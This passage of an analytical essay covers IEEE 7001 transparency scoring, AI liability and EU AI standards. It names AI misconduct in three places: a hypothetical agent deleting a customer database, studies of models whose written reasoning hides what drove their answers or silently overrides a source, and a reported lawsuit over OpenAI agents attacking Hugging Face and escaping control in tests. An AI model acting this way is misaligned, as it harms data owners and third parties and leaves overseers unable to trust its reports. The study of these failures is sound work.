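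A more basic problem emerged in late 2021, when Schor and colleagues surveyed 40 people who build algorithmic systems and interviewed 22 of them. They showed each interviewee a scenario from the draft, on either content moderation or credit scoring, and one of the user levels that the draft recommends for it. Only four interviewees found the level appropriate, half found it appropriate under certain conditions, and the rest did not. One engineer, asked about the accessible information that level 1 requires, objected that nobody had specified who the users were or what they needed to know. On whether a company had provided that information, the engineer said, "Nope, can't answer that question." The sample was small and mostly European, but this objection does not depend on the sample, because a yes-or-no test works only if two assessors would give the same answer.

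The survey also casts doubt on the order of the levels. Of the 32 people who rated level 2 for users, 16 called it difficult to provide, compared with 11 of 31 for level 3 and 12 of 31 for level 4. The drafters had expected narrower standards, such as those for vehicles or healthcare, to make their general definitions more precise.

Since 2022 the standard has been used more visibly in research than in industry, and published scores for real products are hard to find. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) compares its own checklist with IEEE 7001. The checklist covers details that the standard's medical diagnosis example leaves out, such as whether an explanation indicates how confident the system is. It does not sort its questions by stakeholder, and it omits the black box as unnecessary for explanation.

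### A language-model agent on the investigator scale

IEEE 7001 covers chatbots and systems that use machine learning, so it also applies to a language-model agent, a program in which a language model carries out a task by operating other software. The scoring that follows is an illustration and does not come from IEEE or the drafters. Suppose a company lets an agent maintain its software, and the agent deletes a customer database.

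The lower levels are easy to meet. For level 1, the company can keep copies of the files and web pages the agent saw. For level 2, it can keep a time-stamped log of every instruction, every result the agent read and every command it issued. This is easier for an agent that works entirely through software than for a robot bear that crawls around a bedroom. Level 3 adds an agreed log format and the agent's high-level decisions, such as a decision to rebuild the database from scratch, which the agent may well have written into its plan.

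Level 4 requires the reasons for those decisions, and by the reasoning applied to nextVac, an agent with so many possible behaviours should meet it. The agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out on the way to an answer or action, is the obvious source, but it may leave out what determined the action. It is more text from the same network, whereas Wortham and colleagues' display was reliable because it showed the state of the program that was choosing the robot's actions.

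Researchers have tested for such omissions by planting a hint in a question and checking whether the model mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an early experiment that reordered the answer options to favour one of them. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the favoured option, never mentioned the order, and wrote detailed justifications even when the answer was wrong. Models also make mistakes in their written steps and still reach the right answer, so some of their reasoning must happen outside those steps. Newer models trained to reason do better, but a 2025 study found that they acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026).

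*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined three models that had to work faithfully from a source document. In 65.1% of its chains of thought, Claude Sonnet argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to discuss the document's structure without mentioning that it was overriding the content. DeepSeek-V3 was the most faithful, at 81.3%. All three are well behind the best models of late 2026, but Claude's and GPT-4o's failures would affect an investigation differently. Claude's reasoning looks responsible to anyone who does not know the original instruction. Because the investigator levels are cumulative, a level 4 log would include that instruction, and an investigator could see that Claude had not followed it. The investigator would find no stated reason for GPT-4o's departures from the source.

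Other results are more encouraging. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work showing that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, although models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their written steps more closely, whereas some earlier tests had suggested that they were less faithful. An agent may need its written reasoning to delete a database in several stages. If so, the log would be good evidence, but an assessor could not assume this in advance.

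There is also no test that would settle whether the agent's stated reasoning is faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that methods for making reasoning more faithful target particular proxies for faithfulness, and that a gain on one measure may not carry over to another. An assessor can confirm that the log has an entry for reasons, but not that the reasons are true. The drafters' definition excludes false information as well as deceptive information, so the agent should not get level 4 based on its chain of thought alone, and on present evidence it scores 3.

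An investigator could still find out by experiment what the decision depended on, regardless of what the agent had written. With a full level 2 log and the same model, the investigator could rerun the agent from just before the deletion, change one detail at a time, and see which changes prevent it. This might take many runs because a model can act differently each time. The log would also have to identify the exact version of the model, but the robot's version number is optional in the 2022 specification for the ethical black box.

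## Who answers for an AI system: engineers, companies and the law

Finding out why an agent deleted a database does not establish who must pay for the damage. The 2017 column barely covers that question, but in other talks and writing Bryson considers whether the engineer, the company or the machine itself should be held responsible.

### The machine

In 2017 the European Parliament recommended that the European Commission consider a special legal status, the "e-person", for machines that learn. Bryson opposed the idea in a talk to BCS, Britain's professional body for computing. The trade publication DataIQ gives no date for the talk, but she was still at Bath, which places it between 2017 and January 2020.

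Bryson argued that if the law could hold an artefact responsible, powerful people and organisations would gain "the ultimate fall guy" and could avoid legal and tax liabilities. "Try suing a bankrupt robot," she said. If a delivery firm could transfer its liabilities to its robots, for example, a pedestrian injured by one would have a claim against a machine with no money, while the firm kept the revenue.

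Companies are legal persons too, and their shareholders usually lose no more than they invested, but a company has directors who can lose their jobs or go to prison. Requiring every robot to carry insurance would protect a pedestrian no better than requiring the firm to buy it, so the robot's legal status would add nothing.

Bryson's other reason concerns evidence. A court guesses whether people were diligent partly from whether they seem to be lying when they testify. AI gives no such sign, but investigators can examine its code, logs, reliability and outcomes, as they would in an audit.

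Bryson (2024), in *Human Experience and AI Regulation*, adds that a machine could have interests only if somebody designed it to, for instance by leaving out a backup for its memory. She describes most commercial AI as an extension of the corporation that provides it. Her case against legal personhood does not depend on whether machines can feel, which makes it stronger than the IEEE committee's claim that nobody can make an engineered AI suffer.

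### The engineer and the company

In the BCS talk Bryson compared AI developers to architects, who learn about law and policy as undergraduates. She said that anyone with enough money and land could once put up a building, until society decided that buildings should not fall on people, and that AI products were now harming people too. "We need to maybe license undergraduates like the architects get licensed," she said, and maybe inspect some products the way inspectors check buildings.

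Bryson took a different position in a May 2026 InfoQ interview, *Accountability is the Goal for AI, with EU Regulations Supporting Transparency*, objecting to the view that software engineers need licences like doctors and owe an individual duty for the systems they design. She agreed that engineers are professionals and may have a moral obligation to blow the whistle if they see a problem. But she did not think each fault could be matched to a particular programmer who should have reported it, so she placed liability with "the entire company that developed the software".

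Bryson seems to have changed her mind about licensing, though her earlier suggestion was tentative. Her earlier and later views on liability differ mostly in emphasis. She had argued for licences on the grounds of training, and DataIQ does not report her saying that a licensed engineer should pay for a defective product. She still supports inspecting products, through audits.

Licensing and company liability are also compatible. An engineer whose manager wants to skip a safety test has a better reason to refuse if the engineer could lose their licence for agreeing. Company liability gives the manager a reason to run the test, but it doesn't protect the engineer if the manager decides to take the risk.

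### Audits and "decent DevOps"

Bryson sees transparency as a means to accountability. People improve their practices by answering to one another, and transparency lets others see whether a company did what it should have done. She told InfoQ that the audits under the EU's AI Act and its Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, are process audits. Auditors will ask whether the company followed best practice, what tests it ran and how it knew the system was ready for release, rather than check what each neuron in a network does.

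According to Bryson, the AI Act means that anyone building a system that could alter people's lives had "better do decent DevOps". DevOps combines the development and operation of software through version control, automated testing, logging and continuous monitoring. She had recommended something similar at BCS, citing Facebook, where staff changed the code continuously and automated systems checked for behaviour the company did not want. She said developers cannot prevent every error, but they can keep checking for them.

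A process audit demands less than the upper levels of IEEE 7001, because a company can produce its test records without explaining any single decision. In *AI, Corporate Responsibility, and Democratic Legitimacy*, Bryson (2025) defends this lower requirement by pointing out that far more complex human institutions work adequately even though no individual understands them in every detail. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because an auditor at a bank can question the people who approved a loan, whereas a language model's account of its own decision may be wrong.

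A careful process can also end in a harmful product. Bryson argues that a company should not deliver a system if it cannot tell whether the outputs are acceptable, and that the law should favour the simplest AI that does the job. Taken literally, that first requirement would keep many language-model agents off the market, because no company can check in advance everything they might do. It is more workable if it requires tests to cover the uses for which the company sells the system.

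Bryson does not expect companies to do all this voluntarily. In her 2024 article she judged that soft law, including the EPSRC principles she helped write, had not proved adequate. She prefers the Digital Services Act's approach, under which companies must assess the risks of their own services and regulators check those assessments.

### A defect in the supply chain

Bryson told InfoQ that the EU's new Product Liability Directive treats digital products as products, and she compared software to cars. Customers can sue a car's manufacturer over a design defect even if the fault began with a supplier. The manufacturer has to investigate, and whether it can recover the money from the supplier depends on its contracts and on whether the supplier is solvent.

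Suppose the maker of the care robot that watches for falls buys its detection software from another firm. The supplier sends an update that reduces false alarms but stops the software from recognising a slow slide from a chair, and the maker installs it on every robot. A woman slides to the floor, lies there overnight, and wins €200,000 in damages from the maker, without needing to know that the supplier exists.

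The maker then runs the robot's recording through both versions of the software and finds that the old one would have raised the alarm. Under their contract, the supplier must repay losses from defects up to €150,000, so the maker bears the other €50,000. If the supplier is bankrupt, the maker may have to bear the whole loss. If the robot did not log which version it was running, the maker may be unable to prove its claim. And if the maker never tested the update on slow falls, the supplier can argue that the maker is partly to blame.

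The programmer who adjusted the alarm may be an important witness but, in Bryson's view, owes the woman nothing. European product liability does not depend on carelessness, so good test records would not defeat her claim. But they would help the maker recover money from the supplier and show a regulator that it had exercised due diligence.

### How a standard gains legal force

Since 1985 the EU has limited much of its product legislation to essential requirements and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. The European Commission requests a standard from one or more of three recognised bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, whose experts draft it. The Commission then checks the text and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the requirements it covers (the "presumption of conformity"), but a company may also show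 compliance in another way.

This gives companies a much stronger reason to comply than a voluntary standard does. But IEEE is not one of the three bodies, so a robot that reached level 5 of IEEE 7001 for every group would gain no presumption. BS 8611 could not support the presumption in its present form either, because documents that contain only guidance cannot do so, according to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief by the Commission's Joint Research Centre. IEEE's work could still matter if European drafters borrowed from it.

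### What Europe could use from the IEEE standards

In *AI Watch* (2023), Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues examined that possibility for the Joint Research Centre while the AI Act was still a proposal. They reviewed eight IEEE documents: five standards or drafts and three sets of certification criteria. Two experts assessed each document separately, then agreed on scores from 0 to 1 for how broadly and deeply it covered the Act's requirements. The researchers described the scores as only indicative. A dash in the table means they did not score the document on that requirement.

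| Requirement in the AI Act | IEEE 7000 | P7001 | P7003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 0.56 | – | 0.56 |
| Data and data governance | 0.25 | – | 0.60 |
| Record-keeping | – | 0.75 | – |
| Transparency and information for users | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Human oversight | – | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | – | – | 0.12 |

P7001, the transparency standard, scored lowest of the three on transparency. The Act's article on transparency mainly requires instructions for use, whereas P7001 deals mostly with explanations of a system's behaviour. P7001 did best on record-keeping because it gives developers practical guidance on logging inputs, outputs and decisions. The column's demand for a flight recorder therefore fitted European law better than its demand for explanations.

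Soler Garrido and colleagues thought some of P7001's highest levels might require experimental research methods, while the Commission wanted consolidated and robust ones. They also found words such as "detailed", "appropriate" and "accessible" too imprecise to be assessed uniformly, much as the engineer in Schor and colleagues' interviews did. P7001 also had little about how a person could intervene in a system's operation, which is part of human oversight.

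IEEE 7000 has been valued for its traceable requirements. However, it mainly covers the early stages of design, while the EU AI Act requires risk management for as long as a system is in use. The standard also doesn't prescribe which values a company should adopt, so a company could follow every step and still overlook the risks the Act is meant to address.

The draft on bias filled a gap, since comparable work at ISO and its sister body IEC was much less advanced. It had useful advice on data, including how to spot proxies for protected characteristics. It was weaker on how to choose measures of fairness and separate justified from unjustified bias. Gornet and Maxwell would leave these choices to lawmakers and courts.

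Soler Garrido and colleagues urged European drafters to use this material, but it is unclear how much of it the drafters used because CEN and CENELEC do not release their working documents. The Joint Research Centre's later brief refers drafters to work by ISO and IEC, which European bodies can adopt under existing agreements. ISO has also published IEEE 7000, so that standard could be adopted the same way.

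The European Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, as a way to meet the EU AI Act's requirement for a quality management system, partly because the standard and the Act define "risk" differently. The Joint Research Centre similarly criticises international standards in general because they tend to protect an organisation's objectives, while the Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and rights.

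### The European standards in late 2026

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023. The two bodies missed the first deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, one harmonised standard came out that month and the rest were still in development. The published standard covers quality management systems for organisations that provide AI, which is the part of the Act closest to Bryson's idea of a process audit. It creates a presumption of conformity only once the Official Journal cites it.

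The delay was one reason the EU amended the Act in 2026. Most of its rules have applied since 2 August 2026, but the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes mostly cosmetic and says that they only gave Brussels more time. She argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and a later deadline does not reduce those demands.

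Standards for general-purpose models, including large language models, are further behind. By October 2026 the European Commission had not requested any. It refers providers of these models to a code of practice, but following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity.

### Who writes the standards

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It argued that a few large companies dominate the drafting of AI standards. Since the EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law, the group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the meeting minutes, and to make consultants name their clients.

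The Commission replied that turning legal requirements into technical ones takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of those technical requirements. It rejected using the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to its own expert groups, because they would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. It also cited a survey in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts on the drafting committee. Trade unions, consumer groups and small businesses have representatives on the committee, and the small-business body leads the working group on risk and quality management.

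The survey is weak evidence. The Commission admits that it has no official statistics on the experts' affiliations, and the results are on a platform the public cannot access. "Independents" could include the consultants whose clients the complainant wanted to identify. A head count also doesn't show who has the time and money to attend every meeting and write the text.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) records that she found no maladministration in the Commission's supervision. She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society, but she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions. Her decision does not settle whether companies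 have too much influence over the drafts.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. No engineer or agent is a defendant, so the case can be read as a test of Bryson's view that the company should answer for its AI systems, though the complaint does not make that comparison.

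Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. According to the complaint, the company told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. In Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Most of these allegations concern the company's process, which a court could examine through records without knowing what happened inside any model.

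The legal basis differs from Bryson's car example because the agents attacked during a test and Bonta is not suing on behalf of a customer with a defective product. He relies on California's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from them.

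He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would together owe $400,000, much less than the "fortune" that Bryson wants regulators to charge. Counting violations differently could produce a much larger sum, and the order to change practices may matter more than the penalty.

OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), its spokesperson says the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. This claim could help OpenAI by suggesting that even careful companies have the problem, or hurt it by suggesting that the company knew of the danger. An agreed standard for isolating and monitoring agents during tests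 would give the court a benchmark for judging OpenAI's conduct.
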